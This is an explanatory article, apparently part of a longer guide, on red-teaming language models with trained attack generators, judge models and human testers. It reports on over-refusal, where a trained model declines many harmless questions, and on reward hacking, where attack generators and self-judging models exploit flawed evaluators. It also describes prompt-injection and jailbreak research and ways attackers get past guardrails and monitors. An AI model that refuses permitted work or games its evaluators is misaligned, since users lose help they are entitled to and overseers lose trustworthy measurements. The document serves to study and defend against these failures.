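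Other evidence suggests that an imperfect judge can still guide a useful search. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applied a similar correction to a new attack. Success rates fell, particularly on a model with a strong defence, but the optimised attack remained clearly better than its starting version. *PISmith* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to hide instructions in material that the target model reads, and a judge model to classify whether the target had carried them out. Two people who did not know the judge's labels agreed with it on 196 of 200 cases, which included both successes and failures. It is easier to determine whether a model carried out a particular instruction than whether a reply is harmful, which may explain much of the difference.

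*PISmith* treats the four disagreements among 200 cases, all of them successes that people doubted, as showing a false-positive rate of at most 2%. However, a false-positive rate is calculated over failed attacks only, not all cases. If half of the 200 had failed, the rate would be about 4%.

Using a second judge at test time is a cheaper precaution than collecting human labels. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) names reward hacking as a basic difficulty and checks its results with both people and a judge that did not supply the reward. A second judge catches errors that only the first one makes, but it helps less with errors they share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

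### Wins that are invalid or off target

A judge can describe a reply correctly and still wrongly record it as a successful attack. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that check the inputs and outputs of the bank's language models.

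In one task, the attacker must write a text that contains a specific piece of personal information, such as a given phone number, without a detector catching it. If the attacker omits the number or changes a digit, the detector has nothing to find and flags nothing, which looks like a successful evasion. The attacker could keep earning reward this way without ever testing the detector. The scoring therefore gives credit only if the text contains the exact value specified.

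Checking for the value is difficult because the attacker may write it in an unusual form. A strict check rejects valid attacks and discards useful training signal, while a loose one rewards invalid attacks. Liu and colleagues compared several checkers on 800 texts written by the attacker. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on texts that contain the value and its accuracy on texts that don't.

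| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Present values missed | Absent values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model checker | 87.8% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Text recognition plus matching | 88.0% | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev, a model built for such decisions | 97.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Jev and Opus were also the best two on 1,200 cases adapted from a public dataset, both with a balanced accuracy of about 98%.

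A classifier can also count an attack as successful when it caused a different failure from the one intended. Each attack has a goal, such as getting the system to break a particular policy, and Opus decided whether the reply achieved it. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 attacks that Opus had marked as successful, but for which its written explanation suggested it might have credited some other fault. One of the researchers read all 274 and found that none had achieved the intended goal.

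This proves that Opus can record false successes, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected cases that already looked suspicious. A single reviewer also made all the decisions. When Jev scored the same cases, it rejected 223 of them (81%). Some of these rejections may reflect Jev being stricter in general, since it also rejected about a third of the successes Opus had recorded in a broader comparison. The test includes no genuine successes, so it cannot measure how often Jev would wrongly reject them.

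Liu and colleagues trained another small model, Laya, on Opus's decisions, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. Agreement with a judge that makes known mistakes is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model trained on the judge's decisions may learn those mistakes too. The researchers did not test Laya on the 274 false wins and have not yet measured whether better scoring changes what the attacker learns.

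Software faults can also create false successes. If the target returns an empty reply or the scorer's answer is unreadable, the bank's system records no success and leaves the attempt out of training.

The health company could meet both kinds of false win. Suppose it is looking for replies that omit emergency advice for newborns. If the generated question doesn't give the child's age, a reply without that advice may be reasonable, so the win is invalid. If the question is valid and the reply gives the emergency advice but the wrong dose, the failure is dangerous but isn't the one the company was testing for. The company should keep that reply and record it as a dosing error. Counting it as an omission would inflate the omission rate and might lead the company to fix the wrong problem.

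### An audit of 10,000 replies

The company can estimate how many failures are real by having people read a random sample of the replies. Suppose it collects 10,000 replies to the trained generator's questions, and the classifier flags 6,000 of them. Physicians read 200 flagged replies and judge 90 harmful (45%). They also read 200 unflagged replies and judge 6 harmful (3%).

The company weights each result by the size of its group:

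0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 3% = 27% + 1.2% = 28.2%.

About 2,820 of the 10,000 replies are therefore harmful, less than half of the 6,000 that the classifier flagged. For a 95% margin of error, the company calculates

1.96 × √(0.6² × 0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.4² × 0.03 × 0.97/200) = 4.2 percentage points.

The true share is probably between 24% and 32%. It describes these 10,000 replies, and another training run could produce a different figure.

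The unflagged replies add only 1.2 points here, but the company knows this only because people read them. If 60 of the 200 had been harmful, the estimate would have been 39%, while a correction based on flagged replies alone would still have given 27%.

Unflagged replies make up a larger share of the harmful ones when the classifier flags fewer replies. In the next table, physicians still judge 45% of flagged replies and 3% of unflagged ones harmful, and only the share that the classifier flags changes.

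| Share of replies flagged | Estimated share harmful | Harmful replies that the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 21% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 77% |

In the last row, auditing only the flagged replies would put the harmful share at 0.9%, less than a quarter of the estimate from auditing both flagged and unflagged replies. In a real evaluation, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks among 1,040 replies that Wan and colleagues had a person label. Checking only the replies it flagged would have given a success rate of 2.6% instead of 4.6%.

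Missed failures also show what the classifier has not learned to detect. If the six unflagged replies all left out emergency advice, the company would know that its classifier tends to miss that omission. Training would never have steered the generator toward such replies, because it gets no reward when the classifier scores a reply as safe.

Six cases are too few for a precise estimate of how much the classifier missed. The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged group runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or between 55 and 255 harmful replies among the 4,000 unflagged. The company could narrow the overall margin of error by reading more flagged replies, where the results vary most. With 326 flagged and 74 unflagged replies, the margin would shrink from 4.2 to about 3.6 points. But the physicians would then expect to see only two missed failures instead of six, so the even split is probably better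 for a team that also wants to improve its classifier.

The choice within each group has to be random. If the physicians read the flagged replies that scored highest or looked most alarming, the 45% would not apply to the rest. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit of 240 replies that deliberately included many on which automated judges disagreed. This is a good way to study difficult cases, but the paper warns that the audit's proportions do not estimate the attack success rate.

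A team can get both benefits by treating the replies its evaluators disagree about as a separate group with its own weight. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the eight evaluators disagreed about 112 of the 1,040 replies, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. A reviewer could read all 112 replies, then read random samples of the replies on which the evaluators agreed.

The readers should not know which replies the classifier flagged, because this could influence them. In *SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that operate computers, researchers drew 100 records at random regardless of outcome and hid the original labels and the judge's decisions from the people who checked them. The checkers agreed with the judge on 96 records, and all four disagreements were false alarms by the judge.

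Human mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If the physicians wrongly called 2% of safe replies harmful, they would produce about four false findings among 200 unflagged replies, which could account for most of the six. A second physician should therefore check every unflagged reply the first calls harmful, and some the first calls safe. Some replies may remain undecided. In the 240-reply audit, 108 were still ambiguous or only partly compliant after two readers settled their disagreements. The company could calculate the estimate twice, once counting such replies as harmful and once as safe.

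One audit at the end of training shows how many failures are real, but not whether the generator has been learning to exploit the classifier, because a classifier that was equally imprecise from the start would give the same result. The company therefore needs audits at several points in training. Suppose that early on the classifier flags 20% of replies and 60% of those are harmful, while later it flags 60% and only 10% of those are harmful. The share of all replies that are both flagged and harmful has fallen from 12% to 6%. The company should then go back to the earlier version of the generator, which finds twice as many real failures and leaves people far fewer false alarms to read.

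## Feeding the results into further rounds

The audit gave the health company 400 new labels, for 96 harmful replies and 304 harmless ones. The 110 harmless replies that the classifier had flagged are as useful as the harmful ones, because they show it where it was wrong. With these labels the company can improve the classifier, repair the assistant and attack again. The order matters:

1. Set aside some of the new prompts and labels for testing, before any training.
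2. Retrain the classifier on the other new labels together with all the earlier ones.
3. Check the new classifier on ordinary replies as well as replies to attacks.
4. Repair the target model, or put a filter in front of its users.
5. Train the prompt generator again, this time against the repaired model, and have people label a sample of the replies.

The classifier is updated before the target model, which would otherwise learn the classifier's mistakes. If the old classifier gave a high harm score to any reply that named a drug, training the target model to lower that score would teach it to stop naming drugs.

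To fix the assistant, the company could train it on the prompts that caused failures, each paired with a reply corrected by a physician. It could also use reinforcement learning to reward replies with low harm scores. Either way, the training should include harmless questions, or the assistant may learn to always refuse. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI rewards its target models for resisting an attack and also for finishing their original task.

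If the company uses the classifier as a filter instead, people or a different evaluator have to find the failures in the next round, because the classifier would miss the same harmful replies that it missed as a filter.

The prompt generator needs retraining because the old prompts would mostly test whether the assistant had learned them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise argues that training on a fixed dataset leaves a model vulnerable to any attack the dataset lacks. OpenAI has trained a series of stronger red-teaming models and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2.

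### What to hold back

A prompt generator produces many versions of the same question, so splitting its prompts at random would put near-copies of training prompts in the test set.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split can inflate a classifier's score. He trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. Using one language model's activations, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

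The health company should therefore hold out a whole source of prompts, such as a separately trained generator or a set written by people. It should hold out labellers too, because if one physician labels both the training data and the final test, a good result may mean only that the classifier has learned that physician's habits. The physicians who label the final test should be new to the project and not know which version of the assistant wrote each reply. Once the company has used a test set to choose between versions, it should move that set into the training data and collect another.

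### Human attackers, round after round

The best early measurements come from projects in which people attacked a classifier directly, without a target model. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a classifier on Wikipedia discussions to detect offensive messages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier scored as safe. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, split them into training, validation and test sets, added nine safe messages for each offensive one, and retrained the classifier.

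Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. The extra requirement hardly affected the scores, because less than 1% of the workers' messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

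The attacks also became subtler. About 1% of those in the third round contained profanity, compared with 18% of the offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier. To test whether training on attacks worked better than training on these ordinary offensive messages, the researchers trained another classifier on 3,000 of the ordinary ones. Its F1 score on the test messages from all three rounds was 41.8%, compared with 67.6% for the classifier trained on attacks.

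The retraining lowered precision on the original Wikipedia data from 85% to 71%, so the share of false alarms among flagged messages nearly doubled. Recall rose only from 82% to 86%.

The researchers then asked workers to continue a conversation, so a message could be harmless alone but offensive as a reply. The workers' average score rose again, to 2.89. The true increase may have been larger, since an appendix reports that 77% of these messages got past both classifiers. With two tries per point, that rate would give a score of about 4.7. The three earlier rounds of improvement had protected the classifier mainly against the kind of attack used in those rounds.

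Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a classifier that almost never failed. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they had a language model continue short story excerpts by one sentence, and trained a classifier to reject any continuation that injured a character. They attacked it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand.
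- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514.
- Contractors wrote another 4,904 with software that suggested edits.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. For the comparison, they removed one ordinary example for each attack they added, so that a larger training set could not explain the improvement. They had also tried and failed to train a language model to carry out the attacks.

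For the final test, contractors attacked all four classifiers, the original and one from each round. Each day, each contractor faced a randomly chosen classifier without knowing which it was. Two people labelled every successful attack, and a third settled disagreements. With the editing software, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 against the last. In a smaller test without the software, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

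An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. In a set of about 100,000 new story excerpts, each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury. All four also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. That did little damage here, because a story can go on in many ways and the language model could write another sentence. The same rejection rate could do more damage with medical questions, which have fewer good answers.

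The doubled time probably overstates how robust the last classifier was. The failures contractors found later tended to be borderline cases, but when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found blunt descriptions of injury that it had labeled safe. The attacks that worked on the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of these failures were old ones that training had not fixed.

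### StepSafe and TriPlay-RL

Dinan and Ziegler let their attackers look for failures wherever they liked. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes StepSafe, which directs the search. StepSafe is a monitor for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending files. Before each action, the monitor decides whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop.

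The researchers ran the monitor on its training data, sorted its errors by type of violation, and listed the types with few examples. GPT-5.6 then wrote 512 new cases, 328 to address the monitor's errors (both false alarms and misses) and 184 to add examples of the types that had few. Each unsafe case is paired with a harmless one that has the same history up to the decisive action, where one detail differs, such as the recipient of a file. Topic and style don't distinguish the two, so the monitor has to learn which detail matters.

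The health company could also write twin prompts. In one, a parent asks about a fever of 38.5°C in a six-week-old, and in the other, a parent asks about the same fever in a six-year-old who is drinking and playing normally. Advice to rest at home could be dangerous for the baby but reasonable for the older child.

Gu and colleagues report that the new cases helped the monitor catch more violations without blocking more harmless work. They used these cases only for training and tested the monitor on five existing benchmarks, which is good practice. In the first of their three rounds they wrote the cases, in the second they checked them, and in the third they rewrote the messages in more natural language and checked them again. None of the rounds attacked the improved monitor, so a team that copies the design would still need to find out whether a second set of targets, drawn from that monitor's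 errors, would improve it further.

*TriPlay-RL* repeats the whole cycle many times and trains three models in turn: a prompt generator, a target model and an evaluator. The evaluator labels each of the target model's replies as unsafe, a bare refusal, or safe and helpful, and the target model receives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 respectively. Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the largest target model fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. The model's reasoning and coding scores barely changed.

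The evaluator is trained on replies that the attacks produce, labelled by a vote among several other models. On a separate test of 3,000 replies, the largest evaluator's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%, while the smallest evaluator's rose from 48.2% to only 56.2%. The test probably leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers kept only replies on which two automated labelling methods agreed. The replies also came from public benchmarks, not from attacks in later rounds, where an evaluator that had drifted would make most of its mistakes.

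| Project | Who or what attacks | Where human labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The attackers decide what is offensive |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors, with GPT-3 paraphrasing | Contractors label all the training and test data |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | None in the new cases, which GPT-5.6 also reviews |
| *TriPlay-RL* | A trained prompt generator | 200 starting prompts from HarmBench, and expert checks on the evaluator's test set |

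Neither 2026 project describes people labelling new training examples. Using models to label them makes each round less expensive, but a mistake the models share can affect every round. *TriPlay-RL* itself warns that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors.

### Refusals of harmless questions

A target model can avoid harm by refusing anything that resembles an attack. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on prompts from a generator that had learned to attack it. The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it helped with only 44.4% of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures and 8% of those set in games or fiction. The paper gives no figure for the original model on these questions, so the effect of training is uncertain.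 The model's score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

A team that tested only ordinary requests would have missed the problem. After every round, the health company should test the assistant on a fixed set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It should count overly cautious answers as well as refusals, because an assistant that sends every child with a fever to hospital is not much use, even if it never refuses.

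Over-refusal can be avoided. *MAGIC* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a target model together, reports large safety gains without it. In StepSafe, feedback on violations alone lowered the share of safe tasks that the monitor left undisturbed from 79.1% to 77.1%. The researchers then had the monitor write rules about its own false alarms, and kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms in its test and none of the matched violations. With these rules, the share rose to 80.0%.

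### Gains limited to familiar attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues also trained a second copy of the model on successful prompts from a single published attack method. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which here gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. On two sets of harmful requests, the copy's score for that attack fell by 87% and 72%. For three other methods, the change ranged from a 26% fall to a 1% rise. The model trained on the generator's prompts did worse than the copy against the single attack, with falls of 28% and 20%, but better against the other three. Across all five methods tested, none of which it had trained on, its average score fell by 43%, compared with 29% for the copy.

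Even so, one attack that had hardly worked before became more effective, and its score on one set rose from 0.040 to 0.115. A team should therefore keep testing attacks that failed, as well as those that succeeded. All these scores come from automated judges.

### An evaluator that drifts

As the target model improves, harmful replies become rarer, which lowers the classifier's precision. Suppose the health company's classifier catches 80% of harmful replies and flags 10% of harmless ones. If 30% of replies under attack are harmful, it flags 31% of all replies, and 77% of those flags are correct. After two rounds of repairs, only 3% of replies are harmful. The same classifier now flags 12.1% of replies, and only 20% of those flags are correct. If the company retrained on flagged replies without having people label them, four out of five examples it treated as harmful would be harmless.

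Retraining the classifier in each round should help. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, updating an evaluator together with the model it scores keeps the evaluator current, but may make their shared errors permanent. The survey recommends including human preferences from outside the loop.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far a language model can drift when it trains on its own judgements. The model answered school maths problems and judged its own answers. As it trained, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou could see this gap by checking the answers against a key that was not used in training. When judges from three model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

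Making the judge work out its own answer before considering the one it was given cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. The health company could have a judge model write its own advice before it assesses the assistant's, which might expose a missing warning. The gain would probably be smaller, though, because medical advice has no single correct wording to match. The company's nearest equivalent to the answer key is a set of physicians' labels that no model trains on.

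A judge that keeps learning inside such a loop does not always drift. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge's score on an outside benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, and its accuracy on safety questions stayed near 99%.

The prompt generator can drift too. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a generator whose reward kept rising while its prompts no longer contained harmful requests. In *CHASE*, the share of the generator's attacks that got an answer rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, but their average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The target model would seem to have become less safe if judged only by the share of attacks it answered.

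### When to stop

The company could stop when another round brings little improvement. In *CHASE*, the average harm score over the five outside attacks fell from 0.479 to 0.272, then 0.162, then 0.115, so the third round reduced it less than a quarter as much as the first. But a small gain may only mean that the prompt generator is no longer finding new attacks, which is likely if its attacks have become less varied. Dinan and colleagues would have had good reason to stop after their third round, just before a new form of attack succeeded. Before stopping, the company should try at least one unfamiliar kind of attack, such as conversations over several messages.

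Small gains are also hard to measure. If physicians read 400 replies after each of two rounds and the harmful share falls from 10% to 8%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the company cannot tell whether the second round helped.

Evidence that the remaining risk is below a limit is a better reason to release a product than a lack of further progress. Ziegler and colleagues doubled the time it took to find a failure to 26 minutes, but at that rate one person would still find about 90 in a 40-hour week. The company could instead require that skilled testers find no dangerous reply in a fixed number of hours. If failures turn up at random, finding none in *T* hours gives 95% confidence that the average time to find one is more than *T*/3. Forty hours without a failure would suggest an average of at least 13 hours for testers of that skill using those methods.

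The company should go back to the previous version of the assistant if it sees results such as a clear drop in helpful answers to the harmless look-alikes or the return of an old failure. If an audit shows that most flags are false, the company should pause the attack and collect more labels, because further training would mostly teach the generator to exploit the classifier. It should write down all these limits before the first round, when nobody knows which ones the assistant will miss.

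## Which steps still need people

People in the pipeline define harm, label outputs, write attacks and audit the results. Language models can now do part of each job, and some already write stronger attacks than paid testers. How much of a job a team should hand over to a model depends mostly on whether anyone would notice a mistake. A weak attack wastes a little computing time, but if a model applies the wrong criteria for harm, the error carries through every later step and the results can still look good.

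### Written goals instead of labelled examples

A judge model works from written criteria, so a team can use one to train a prompt generator without collecting new labels. Alex Beutel and three colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024).

A language model first wrote thousands of goals for the attacker, each with a criterion for success. In one harmless example, the goal is to make the target model persuade its user to exercise, and the reply must urge daily exercise to meet the criterion. Reinforcement learning then trained the prompt generator to achieve whichever goal it received. The reward was the probability that a judge model would answer "yes" when asked whether the reply met that goal's criterion. A prompt that succeeds at one goal fails at most others, so the generator can no longer earn consistently high rewards by repeating a single prompt.

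The researchers tried this on indirect prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as a web page, makes a model do something its user did not ask for. No general classifier can detect this, because the same reply may be right for one user and wrong for another. On goals held out from training, the untrained generator succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 2% of the time, and the trained versions 32% to 42%. The same kind of judge supplied the reward and measured success, so its consistent errors would inflate these figures.

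A second task was to get GPT-4 Turbo to write unsafe replies. The goals came from a published collection of attacks by human red-teamers, and a language model only rewrote each attack as a goal and a criterion. The reward was the average of the judge's score and the score from OpenAI's Moderation classifier. In the "several attempts" versions below, the generator makes repeated attacks for each goal and gets a higher reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

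| Method | Replies that Moderation flagged | Replies that met the specific goal | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 1% | not reported | 0.24 |
| Moderation reward only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Reward for each goal | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Reward for each goal, several attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| The same, rewarding differences in style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

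The generators mostly learned to provoke any reply that Moderation would flag, whatever goal they had been given. Averaging the Moderation and goal scores makes this possible, since a reply that gets 1 for Moderation and 0 for the goal still averages 0.5. Multiplying the scores would give that reply zero, but it would also give zero to almost every early attempt, so the generator might never start to improve.

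Beutel and colleagues describe reward hacking as an open problem. They saw some anecdotal signs that narrower criteria reduce it.

### A red-teaming model for unfamiliar goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt generator could learn to attack goals it never trained on. The NVIDIA researchers took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses. Many of the goals, such as getting a model to write malware, fall outside what ordinary safety classifiers detect.

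A large Qwen model received each goal in plain language and wrote specific examples of it, suggestions for the attacker and a rubric for judging replies. A much smaller Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, then learned through GRPO to write the attacks. Its reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output with no readable attack.

garak also has detectors, which are mostly text-matching rules that recognise a particular failure. The researchers kept these out of training and used them to score attacks on the unseen goals. The attacker therefore had no chance to learn the detectors' mistakes.

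| Goals | Who or what judged success | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Judge model with a rubric | 33.9% | 85% |
| Unseen | garak detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Another version of the generator, trained against a different target model, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. The researchers had picked the 29.4% version because it did best on a validation set, without using the unseen goals. A team facing a new goal would have to choose the same way, so 29.4% is the better guide for it.

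The gain on unseen goals is much smaller than the gain on familiar ones. Part of the difference may come from the change of evaluator, because a detector can miss a harmful reply that takes an unexpected form. Some of it looks like overfitting, since success on certain unseen goals peaked early and then fell as training continued.

Training made successful attacks slightly less varied than the untrained model's. An extra reward for diversity helped in some runs and ruined others. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they attribute to the variety of goals and rubrics. An earlier generator, which they trained on a single goal with a garak detector as the reward, wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. However, nobody hand-labelled a sample of the replies to measure how often the judge was right, so subtler errors could have gone unnoticed.

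### Defining harm

In both designs, people chose the broad harms and a model turned them into specific cases. Models are well suited to this because writing thousands of goals and criteria by hand would take weeks, and a person would probably start repeating familiar examples long before finishing.

But a model can change a goal while rewriting it. For some of the unseen goals, Padmakumar and colleagues measured a success rate of zero both before and after training. The large model had altered these goals so much that the generator's attacks no longer matched what garak's detectors tested for. The mismatch was detectable because the detectors existed independently. If the same model had written both the altered goal and the rubric, the two would have matched, and the attack might have scored well.

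Suppose the health company asks for attacks that make its assistant omit emergency advice. A model might write the criterion as "gives incorrect emergency advice". A reply that never mentions emergencies would then count as safe, even though it is the failure the company wanted to find. A physician could catch this by reading the criteria before training. Reading 200 criteria at 30 seconds each would take less than two hours.

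People also shape the results through the instructions they give the attacker. Feffer and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting five real sets of red-teaming instructions into 45 versions. Each version named one of three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. A model wrote 100 attacks from each version and sent them to five target models, and a judge model scored the 20,812 usable replies.

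| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / as a subtype / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The last row is weak evidence against defining harm. The researchers varied the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. The comparison therefore rests on only five texts, which also differed in other ways, no matter how many attacks each produced. The judge also scored every reply on a general scale of compliance. It did not check whether the reply met the definition in the instructions, which would matter to a team concerned with a particular harm.

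The choice of harm affected the results more than the wording did. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5% when they named a specific severe harm. A team could therefore make that model look much safer by writing narrower instructions.

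These were simulations with no human testers, and people may respond to instructions differently. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger commercial model. They recommend publishing the instructions with the results and point out that an exercise cannot show the absence of harms it did not test for.

A model can list candidate harms and write cases, but someone responsible for the product has to decide which harms count. At a health company, for example, that includes deciding whether an accurate but incomplete answer is unsafe. The decision depends on what the company owes its users, so agreement among models would not settle it.

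### Labelling

The failure of ChatGPT-3.5's labels in Casper and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about models in 2026. More recent judges, such as GPT-4o with written criteria, have agreed well with people when the criterion was explicit. Researchers now routinely use models to label datasets too large for people to read. Feffer and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they acknowledge that their figures therefore depend on a single judge.

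Judge models have done much worse on attack outputs that another evaluator had already flagged. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) avoided judges when they built a training set for resisting conflicting instructions. They left out tasks such as jailbreaks because judging success can be subjective and needs a judge model, which they consider prone to reward hacking. They kept only tasks that a short program could score.

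Specialised harms are the hardest to judge. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human evaluation, but only specialists could have judged whether some of the replies were harmful. Model labels are attractive when experts are scarce, but they are also hard to check without those experts.

A company can still save a great deal of expert time by using a judge model to choose which replies the experts read. Suppose a judge screens all 80,000 of the health assistant's ordinary replies and flags 95% of the 800 unsafe ones and 3% of the safe ones. That makes 760 unsafe replies and 2,376 safe ones, so fewer than a quarter of its "unsafe" labels are right, and training a classifier directly on them would be a mistake. But if physicians read 800 of the flagged replies, chosen at random, they should find about 194 unsafe ones, compared with about 8 in a random 800 from the whole collection.

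Even a poor judge helps with this. If it caught 70% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, the physicians would still find about 53 unsafe replies among the 800. They also need to read some replies that the judge did not select, in case it misses a whole kind of harm.

To find out whether a judge can take over more of the labelling, the company could have the judge and two of its own physicians label the same replies, including many suspected failures. If the judge agrees with each physician about as often as the physicians agree with each other, on both unsafe and safe replies, a third physician might add little. The company would need to repeat the comparison on replies to adversarial prompts.

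### Writing attacks

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after OpenAI trained it to put a developer's instructions above a user's. A typical task gave the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and the worker tried to make the model break it. A program checked each reply, so lenient grading could not inflate the number of successful attacks.

A bounty gave the workers a good reason to persist. It was $30 for each person assigned to the task, split among everyone who succeeded. Most tasks had 17 people, so the bounty was usually $510, and a sole winner on a hard task received all of it. Splitting the bounty also discouraged workers from sharing successful attacks, which would have made them look more skilled than they were.

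The last column is calculated from the others.

| Target | Tasks attempted | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the worker succeeded | Attempts for each successful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | about 90 |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | about 450 |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | about 610 |

The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each reply for broken rules. Its benefit is uncertain, because the difference between 11.7% and 7.1% is 4.6 percentage points and the margin of error is about 5. The true margin is probably wider, since each worker attempted several tasks. The results also cover only 804 attempts, although 127 workers with ten tasks each would have made 1,270. If workers skipped tasks that looked hopeless, the true success rates would be lower.

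OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker, but people could still break it in more than a tenth of the tasks. This is evidence for keeping some human attackers. Guo and colleagues also trained a new automated attacker against the finished model, and its success rate kept rising during training, so the result does not show that people are better attackers than machines. They did not compare human and automated attackers on equal terms, and the tasks involved conflicting instructions, not harmful content.

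Anthropic (2026) reports that its automated system, Anvil, found more serious weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers than the best submission from paid outside testers in 23 of 24 comparisons, and tied in the other. Anvil needed one or two days, while the testers had weeks or months.

The 24 comparisons cover eight questions, each put to three generations of classifier, so they are not independent. Anthropic also ran the comparisons and judged the results itself. Even so, such a lopsided result makes it hard to argue that people are still better at finding the most serious attack on a known target.

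People found more kinds of attack than Anvil did. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anthropic sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 kinds. Both sides found 30 of these, people alone found 18, and Anvil alone found 6, so Anthropic would have missed a third of the kinds without the people. The kinds that only people found were generally less effective, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for those that only Anvil found, but a developer may still want to know about them before somebody improves them.

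Human attackers are therefore most useful for trying ideas that the automated search has not tried. The health company could ask nurses who answer telephone helplines to write questions the way worried parents talk, with the child's age missing or the most important symptom mentioned last. A prompt generator trained mainly on tidy written questions might never produce these. The company should not ask human attackers to write thousands of variations on a fever question.

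### Auditing

An audit is easiest to automate when a program can decide the outcome. In IH-Challenge, a language model wrote a scoring program for each task, along with examples of replies that should pass and fail. Automatic tests on those examples removed almost all the programs that did not match their tasks. Guo and colleagues then reviewed the remaining programs by hand, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. This meant that people checked each of these programs once instead of reading every reply it scored.

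Few of the health company's failures would suit this method. A program could check whether a reply contains an emergency number, but not whether the patient needed it. Padmakumar and colleagues found similar limits in garak's detectors, which accurately identify the exact patterns they look for but can miss other forms of the same harm or mistake an unusual refusal for a successful attack.

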